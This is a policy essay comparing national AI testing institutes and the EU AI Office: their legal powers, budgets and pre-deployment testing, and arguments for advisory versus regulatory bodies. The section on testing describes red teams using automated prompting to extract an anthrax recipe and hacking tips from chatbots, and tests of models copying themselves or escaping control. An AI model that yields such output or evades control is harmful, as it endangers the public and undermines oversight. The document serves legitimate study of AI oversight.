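# National AI safety laboratories as research arms of regulators

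## What government AI testing institutes are and how they work

A government AI testing institute is a publicly funded body that measures what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions that had such a body or something close to it by October 2024, and others have followed. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and on dangers serious enough to concern a state, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks.

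Most of these institutes need a company's consent to test its models. They cannot force a developer to hand over a model or hold back a release. People disagree about whether the institutes should gain that power, pass their findings to a body that has it, or leave the testing to somebody else.

### Institutes and regulators

A public body that deals with a risky technology may do up to five things: measure the risk, advise others about it, set rules, compel companies to act, and punish those that do not comply. A testing institute measures and advises. A regulator can also do some or all of the other three, because it has legal power to set or enforce duties on companies. That power is usually statutory, meaning that it comes from an act of a legislature rather than a company's voluntary agreement.

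If testers find that a model gives usable help with making a nerve agent, an institute can tell the developer and the minister, but a regulator with the right statutory power could order the developer to withhold the model and fine it for refusing.

A regulator may make its own measurements or get them from another body. A laboratory is a research arm of a regulator if the regulator uses its findings to make decisions, whether or not the laboratory is part of the regulator. An institute can therefore become a research arm without gaining any power of its own.

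Araujo, Fort and Guest group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and describe all three as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. British ministers have described their institute similarly. When asked in July 2025 how its remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the minister Feryal Clark mentioned only research, saying that the institute studies the risks of advanced AI and their potential impacts, and develops ways to reduce them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

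Technical standards slightly blur the line between advice and regulation. Araujo and colleagues count standards as one of the institutes' three core functions, along with research and cooperation, and found that practice varies widely. The American and Japanese institutes helped develop voluntary standardised procedures for companies, while in the European Union standards feed into a wider regulatory process. A standard that companies may decline to follow is advice, even if it looks official.

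### Origins and names

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million to focus on the most advanced models. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In spring 2026, The New York Times traced the idea to a meeting earlier in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers that the institute now tests. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them.

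On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which kept the abbreviation AISI. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent. It ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Kyle said at the same time that the institute's work would not change. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the new name to January 2025, but the government's own release confirms the February date. The OECD entry also describes a broader mandate, which is partly right, since the institute took on crime but gave up bias.

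The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In 2026 it took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

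Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing Digital Trust Centre, Canada committed C$50 million to a new body, and France opened an evaluation centre as part of a policy that put more weight on innovation. The European Union's AI Office, launched in the same period, evaluates models as the institutes do but is also a regulator. The OECD adds South Korea, and The New York Times adds India, China and Australia. Australia opened its centre in 2026, after a senior member of AISI visited its government in 2025. China's inclusion is doubtful, at least on older evidence, because in 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network.

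### A pre-deployment test, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. AISI also tests models after release, but pre-deployment testing matters more to the argument about powers, because the developer can still change the model or withhold it.

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. No British statute requires developers to sign. In a February 2025 statement, a minister attributed the testing to the strength of the government's partnerships with the companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of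 Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to it.

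Public accounts differ somewhat on what access the AI Security Institute has. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches and unreleased models. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if developers discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. In either case, the institute mainly works by giving models questions and tasks and studying what they do.

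The version of the model also matters, because testers want to learn both what the model can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The version that customers will use is right for testing safeguards but poor for testing capability, because when it refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. To test capability, they want a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off. If the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps its inner workings private, only the developer can supply such a version, and what it agrees to supply limits what the test can show. Testers without that version must first break the safeguards, and if they fail, they cannot easily tell whether the safeguards are strong or the model is weak.

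The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it tests how models could be misused in cyber attacks, how strong their safeguards are, and whether they behave as intended (alignment). It also tests whether people can keep control of models that don't behave as intended, whether models can act autonomously, for example by copying themselves or doing AI research, and how far they can influence people's views. Chemical and biological weapons are another main area of testing. AISI also studies how society can withstand wider use of AI. In one cyber test, a model must carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

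In safeguard testing, experts repeatedly try to make a model give answers it is meant to refuse. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, but the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team, known as a red team because it plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. According to the newspaper, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

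Another kind of test uses a fixed set of questions. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, produced one called DualChem under a joint research agreement. It has 600 chemistry questions, chosen by experts, whose answers could be used for good or harm. It is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. In Scale's own results, reported by FedScoop, roughly 30 frontier models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Contrary to what Scale's researchers expected, models did not refuse more often as the risk of a question rose and its benefit fell. The models mostly answered even the questions they had themselves marked as dual-use. Scale keeps the questions secret because training on them would inflate a model's score.

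After the tests, the institute reports its findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then "report something back to us". The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model. AISI has no power to enforce its opinion at this stage, though that opinion may influence a company that wants to avoid embarrassment or a government that might legislate.

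Publication is the last step, and it is selective. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. AISI has also published a Frontier AI Trends Report, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. But it shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to break a safeguard would help attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking much of the institute's work or seeing what a developer did in response.

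### Parent departments and budgets

AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the British government department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. It was part of DSIT until July 2026. On 22 July the government of Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, announced that it would break up DSIT and share out its functions. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Descriptions of AISI as a DSIT body, including the one on its own website in June 2026, predate this change. Responsibility for AI regulation policy passed to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported, so the people who test frontier models and the people who would draft rules for them now answer to different departments.

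In June 2025, the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that AISI would separate from the government and become an arm's-length body, the British term for a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. A year later AISI still described itself as an organisation within DSIT, and the 2026 reorganisation moved it closer to the prime minister. Jade Leung served as both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she moved to part-time and advisory roles, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

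The figures published for AISI's budget cover different periods. The £66 million a year that the institute quotes is its budget for the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) set aside £60 million for each of the four following years, up to 2029/30. These four years add up to the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025, so that total excludes the £66 million. The plan at that point was to cut annual funding by about 9% in cash terms, although DSIT described the amount as enough to maintain current operations.

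The £360 million in The New York Times is harder to explain, because the newspaper gave no breakdown. It may be AISI's total funding over its lifetime. The budgets from 2025/26 to 2029/30 come to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the period before April 2025. This is a guess, and it does not fit easily with the £100 million that the government had announced for the original task force. The newspaper printed its figure about five months before the government promised AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026, so the figure cannot be the sum of that money and the £240 million, even though the two add up to exactly £360 million.

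HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the package that included the October money. The Treasury set a three-year period for the new funds for a separate institute on the economics of AI, but gave no period for AISI's £120 million. If that money covers the same four years as the earlier plan, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year.

The table compares AISI with four other bodies. The entries for the EU, Japan and Singapore, and the staff figure for CAISSI, come from Araujo and colleagues and describe the situation in 2024. A dash marks a missing figure.

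| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Budget | Technical staff | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | No statute of its own; part of a department | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120m with no stated period | Over 100 | Test by agreement, advise, publish |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST | A centre within NIST; joint work under research agreements | About $10m in 2026 | About a dozen staff of all kinds in 2024 | Test, advise, develop voluntary standards |
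| EU AI Office | European Commission | The EU's AI Act | €46.5m to set up | — | Test, and enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Japan AISI | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Government body set up in February 2024 | Unclear | — | Test, develop standards |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | New role for an existing centre | $37m to set up, in 2022 | — | Research |

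The table supports only one firm comparison of funding, because set-up funds and annual budgets are not comparable. AISI's planned £60 million a year is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or eight times what CAISSI receives, not counting the extra £120 million. AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what AI companies offer. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth more than £1.5 billion.

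### Four arrangements in dispute

Araujo and colleagues recorded three complaints about the early institutes: that they specialised too narrowly, that they duplicated existing standards bodies, and that their close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. The third is a mild form of the worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it oversees. Other critics think the institutes are too weak because companies can ignore them. Proposals for reform fall into four groups, which differ in who would do the measuring and who would compel companies to comply.

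One option is to keep the institute advisory, as Britain does now. It tests AI systems and gives advice, companies cooperate voluntarily, and ministers can still legislate later.

Another option is a merged body that would run the tests, set rules, demand access and punish companies that break the rules. The EU AI Office is the nearest existing example, because it has an AI safety unit inside an organisation that enforces a law.

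A government could instead set up a separate regulator. The institute would continue testing and pass its results to the regulator, which would decide what developers must do. How well this worked would depend largely on whether the regulator could order developers to give the institute access. Britain's 2026 reorganisation partly follows this arrangement, with testing in one department and responsibility for regulation in another, but the country does not yet have a regulator for frontier models.

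The remaining option is testing by third-party evaluators, which belong neither to the developer nor to the government. They may be companies, charities or university groups, and the state might accredit them, pay them, or just read what they publish. CAISI's work with Scale AI partly follows this model, since the private firm helped to build the test and reported the scores. But Max Fenkell, the firm's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

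## The case for an institute that tests and advises but does not regulate

Some defenders of the advisory institute see its lack of legal powers as an advantage rather than a stopgap until legislators act, because an institute that cannot punish anyone may learn more, and sooner. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that institutes in most countries would do their core work better without regulatory duties.

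### Why companies might share more

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model risks exposing trade secrets, and the testers may find something embarrassing. If the testers also work for a regulator, their findings could become evidence in a case against the company, and its lawyers would then have good reason to hand over only what the law required. It is hard to legally require much of what testers want, such as an engineer's honest explanation of a strange result or early notice that a more capable model is coming. A company can offer these things more freely to a body that cannot fine it.

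Araujo and colleagues argue that institutes are better able to work with companies if they leave the strongest powers of the state, including regulation, to other agencies.

The British record is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. AISI has tested more than 30 models by agreement, and companies have fixed weaknesses it found. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a DSIT press release that his company would "continue to work closely" with the institute. But people who know AISI explain its success in other ways. In an August 2026 article, CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, said that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading developers helped build trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded through early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent, and did not mention its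 lack of legal powers.

Araujo and colleagues also think that, apart from any trust between them and the companies, the institutes probably found it easier to negotiate access because they were part of government, and companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If so, the institutes' access depends partly on enforcement powers that they do not hold themselves. The threat of enforcement has not always been enough. AISI said in September 2026 that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" but notes that it relies on developers' goodwill.

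### Reporting uncertain findings early

A regulator that wants to block a release needs findings that will survive an appeal. Its scientists have reason to wait until they are sure, because a mistake could cost the company a lot of money and make the regulator lose its case. An adviser can pass on a suspicion earlier. If the suspicion is wrong, a minister or a developer has wasted some time on it.

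In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

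No regulator could fine a company based on that letter, but a prime minister can use it, and Burnham had it published the same day. It is a good example of what defenders of the advisory model hope for, although one letter cannot show that the absence of penalties made the scientists frank. The letter was also about the whole field. Reporting a weak suspicion about one company's model would be a harder test of their candour, because the institute needs that company's consent to test its next model.

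The public hears little of this candour. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle said that the government could not discuss the results of AISI's model tests publicly. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article in Mint, says that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, that they discuss their concerns about new systems in private, and that many of them want the government to intervene more. Voluntary testing may depend on some of this secrecy, because a company that feared publication would have much the same reason to hold back as one that feared a fine.

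### Changing the tests without changing the law

Rishi Sunak argued from the speed of AI progress when he announced the institute in October 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" and proposed that the government first build its own ability to evaluate models. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that the pace of progress had been a surprise.

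The European Union shows how long legislation can take. It began designing its rules in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and enacted the AI Act in 2024 with duties that phase in over about three years. Key transparency requirements took effect only on 2 August 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* notes.

AISI has been able to move faster. Since May 2024 it has added tests of persuasion and of AI research to its original list without needing a vote in Parliament. Araujo and colleagues attribute this speed to its small size, expert staff and freedom from procedure. A regulator has to show that it acts fairly and openly, which takes time and paperwork.

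This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into an act of Parliament, but a weaker one against legal powers in general, because a law could require developers to give testers access and let the testers choose the tests. The remaining objection is that preparing for appeals would take scientists' time away from designing new tests.

### Results that several regulators can use

Britain already has regulators that deal with AI in their own fields, including the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, Ofcom for communications and online safety, and the Competition and Markets Authority. It would be wasteful for each of them to build a laboratory for frontier models. A single institute can do the difficult measurements and advise all of them. Araujo and colleagues suggest that it could also help other agencies train their own experts.

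This advantage conflicts with the argument from trust. If regulators act on what the institute finds, a company that opens its model to the institute has in effect opened it to the regulators too. The institute could reduce the problem by sharing its methods and general findings, for example that a certain type of safeguard fails easily, and withholding its results on named models, but the regulators would then learn less about the models that worried them most.

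Legislators could also forbid regulators to use information a company volunteers to punish it. American aviation has a similar rule. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and it removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator's own rules prevent it from using the reports to punish the people who filed them, except in cases of accident or crime.

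The same conflict arises between countries. Araujo and colleagues ask how an institute that only does research would exchange information about models with one inside a regulator, as in the European Union, but they do not answer the question.

### What British ministers have said

British ministers defend the same arrangement, but mostly for other reasons. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied, without mentioning the institute, that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under this approach a financial regulator oversees how a bank uses AI, and nobody has to license the model.

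In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI's advisory role would grow to include "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the institute was committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks, and again left regulation to existing bodies, according to Parallel Parliament. She pointed out that data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI.

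Neither minister said that companies would share less with a body that could fine them, and both limited their claim to "most" AI systems. A diagnostic tool in a hospital has a point of use and a regulator, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it is released, even if no regulated business uses it. AISI exists mainly to test models like that, and the ministers did not say in their answers who should regulate them.

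Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has come closer to making the argument from cooperation. In a December 2025 debate, recorded in Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025), he said that AISI "works with AI labs to make their products safer". In September 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, a Cabinet Office spokesperson similarly told LBC that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic" (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*).

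Narayan also told Reuters in August 2026 that the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said that public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism" and called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique". He prefers voluntary testing for as long as it gets results.

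By October he was putting it more firmly. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that the government would not rely on law alone. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example supports his point that law without expertise is weak, but it also supports giving experts some power, because the inspectors were there to enforce the law.

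### The older model: NIST

NIST, the parent body of the American testing centre, has separated measurement from regulation for much longer. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now part of the Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's reference measurements, tests materials and instruments, and publishes technical standards and guidelines. It describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, and other bodies decide whether to make its standards mandatory.

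Araujo and colleagues distinguish between developing a standard and setting one. Experts develop a standard by working out the best practice and writing it down. Setting it means turning that guidance into a rule, often an enforceable one. NIST mainly develops standards.

A NIST document on computer security shows how a voluntary standard becomes binding. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a list of protections for sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers, such as limits on who can log in and records of what users do. The document itself did not bind any company. The Department of Defense then wrote it into its purchasing rules and added a contract clause requiring suppliers that held such information to apply the protections by the end of 2017. A supplier that ignores them now breaks its contract, and the Justice Department can sue one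 that falsely claims to comply. NIST still revises the list but does not enforce it.

AI standards could follow the same path. NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Japan has aligned its AI guidelines for business with it. The European Union's approach falls between advice and compulsion. Companies that follow its code of practice are presumed to comply with the AI Act, while others must prove their compliance in more burdensome ways.

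Britain is moving its institute towards this model. In 2024 it left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. In November 2026 the prime minister's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The comparison with NIST has limits. NIST can buy a weighing scale and test it without asking the manufacturer, but nobody can buy a model before its release. NIST also relies on other bodies to make its standards binding. British regulators could adopt an AISI standard for data protection or online safety, but none has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

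### Whether voluntary testing weakens the appetite for law

Araujo and colleagues also report the objection that voluntary cooperation may reduce support for effective regulation. Ministers who can point to 30 tested models may see no need for a bill, and companies can argue that a law would disrupt cooperation that already works. Araujo and colleagues respond that institutes should be transparent, keep to technical work and advise the agencies that do regulate. This would help prevent an institute from being lenient with the companies it depends on, but they do not explain why a government content with voluntary testing would set up a regulator for the institute to advise.

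Events in Britain give the objection some support. Sunak wanted to understand the technology before legislating, and three years later the country still had no law on frontier models. But voluntary testing has not ended demand for such a law. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). It praised the institute's expertise but listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten critical weaknesses.

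An institute's findings can also make governments more willing to act. After AISI's November letter, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. At home, however, he kept the arrangement voluntary, asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation.

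Defenders of the advisory model could answer much of the objection if the government said in advance what would make it legislate, such as a developer refusing access or declining to fix a serious weakness. In August, Narayan said only that ministers would consider regulation if it "feels like" a way to keep the public safe.

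## The case for joining research and regulation in one body

In June 2023, a few months before Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, the former Labour leader Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint plan called *A New National Purpose*. They wanted Britain to set up a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test advanced AI systems and find out how to control them. The laboratory would aim to become the "brain" of both a British AI regulator and an international one. Blair and Hague wanted much less distance between scientists and enforcement than defenders of the advisory institute do, because they thought nobody yet knew enough about AI to regulate it without doing research at the same time.

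### Regulation as a research problem

Blair and Hague argued that in AI, "regulation is research; research is regulation". A boiler inspector can check a gauge against a fixed limit because engineers know how much pressure a steel vessel can bear. Blair and Hague argued that AI has no comparable body of knowledge. Developers make progress mainly by tinkering, without a theory to guide them, and they do not know everything their models can do. People keep discovering new abilities in models that are already in use. A regulator that wants to forbid a dangerous ability must therefore first work out how to detect it, and may have to start again when the next model appears.

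If tests and rules have to change together, dividing them between two bodies slows every change. The laboratory must explain why last year's test no longer works, and the regulator must understand the explanation before it can rewrite the rule. Test secrecy, for example, concerns both bodies. Companies need to know what a rule requires of them, but scores mean little once a model has trained on the questions. Blair and Hague therefore wanted Sentinel to work out which evaluations to publish and which to keep private. To decide that well, officials have to know how quickly a published test loses its value and how far a company can fairly be judged by a test it has not seen.

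Blair and Hague also distrusted a system in which only the companies understood the technology. Competition gives developers a reason to put safety second, and the two men feared that the firms controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. They wrote that existing government bodies lacked the expertise to question what was happening inside the leading laboratories.

These are good reasons for scientists and rule-makers to work closely together, but weaker reasons for a single organisation. Blair and Hague were unclear about whether they wanted one body or two. They recommended that Britain set up a regulator "in tandem with Sentinel" and said that the laboratory would act partly as an adviser, which suggests two bodies. Elsewhere they said that Sentinel should itself form the international regulatory function within five years. They compared Sentinel loosely to CERN,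 the European physics laboratory, and the future regulator to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The Sentinel design and what Britain built

Sentinel would develop ways to examine and contain the most capable models, and devise rules at the same time. It would keep the government's knowledge close to the frontier without advancing capabilities, and might help coordinate a slowdown. It would also fund research into other kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and control. Companies would first pledge to give Sentinel their code and other details of their models, and countries could later require this by law.

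Blair and Hague thought the laboratory would probably fail unless it met four conditions. It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, legal freedoms like those of ARIA (a British agency that funds high-risk research), a technical expert in charge, and strict information security. They thought not funding the laboratory would be better than giving it too little money to matter.

Britain went on to build much of the laboratory but not the regulator.

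| Proposal in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A laboratory to test the most capable models | AISI does this |
| Funding on the scale of an AI company; DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year | £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 |
| Freedoms set out in law, as for ARIA | AISI has no statute of its own |
| Code and model details from developers, by pledge and perhaps later by law | Access by voluntary agreement |
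| A British AI regulator alongside the laboratory | None for frontier models |
| An international regulator with Sentinel as its "brain" | A network of national bodies that works on shared testing methods |

AISI's budget is about 7% of the sum that Blair and Hague cited for DeepMind, although DeepMind also had to pay for building models. AISI's record suggests that a laboratory can be useful at a much smaller scale than they thought. Britain has no rules for frontier models, so it has not tested their central claim that research and rule-making work better when joined.

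### ControlAI's plan for AISI

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on the most powerful AI, goes further in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* and proposes turning AISI itself into the regulator. The plan places the new regulator under DSIT, as it predates that department's break-up in July 2026.

ControlAI claims that the government had already promised to move AISI from an advisory to a statutory body. Even if it had, a statutory body need not be a regulator. Parliament can pass an act that gives a research institute a secure budget and a board but no power over companies. Ministers' answers in 2025 showed that they preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies.

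Under ControlAI's plan, AISI would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. They would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut the system down.
- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
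- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover many operators that could not train a frontier model in any useful time. A data centre with roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold, but it would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. AISI would have to license these operators, and that work would compete with testing for its staff.

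The regulator would also enforce bans that applied to models of any size. These would forbid systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and would forbid any AI system from improving or developing other AI systems or escaping its assigned environment. They would also forbid developers from building or releasing a model without a robust safety case, meaning a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the model will not do certain dangerous things.

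Under ControlAI's proposal, a new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise the board but would not have the final say. Even this merged body would therefore separate the people who supply evidence from those who decide what to do about it.

### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the nearest thing to a merged body so far. It has an AI Safety unit and a Regulation and Compliance unit, along with other units that promote the use and development of AI in Europe. The United States split its nuclear agency in the 1970s because it combined promotion and regulation in the same way. Many of the powers described below formally belong to the Commission as a whole, so the office's scientists cannot fine a company on their own authority.

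The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may demand the records that the law requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

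If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the documents are sufficient. The Commission can require access to the model through an API, which lets outside software send it questions, or by other means, including the source code.

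In July 2026 the Commission set out what this access could involve, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers use it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, which would help keep their questions secret.

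AISI has to negotiate for all of this. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, which could be a legal basis for demanding a version of the model without safeguards. But the Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model, and it covers only models on the EU market, so a company might avoid an evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe.

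The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement, or appoint them directly from the Act's scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers. The company under evaluation may object to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss that expert if the company clearly proves its case.

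The scientific panel can also prompt an investigation. It has 60 independent members who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority for an alert. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it, according to the text on SpringLex (2025).

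Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", and this condition is the EU's tightest link between research and regulation. A developer may instead offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make its promises binding.

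The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds on first inspection that a company has broken the law, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for them. A lower fine for refusing a test might tempt a company to refuse if it expected to fail.

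### How the office has used its powers

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

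Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that one set of requests, about security, went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and another, about copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

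The security questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Some leading developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request will get another and then risk a fine, according to Euractiv.

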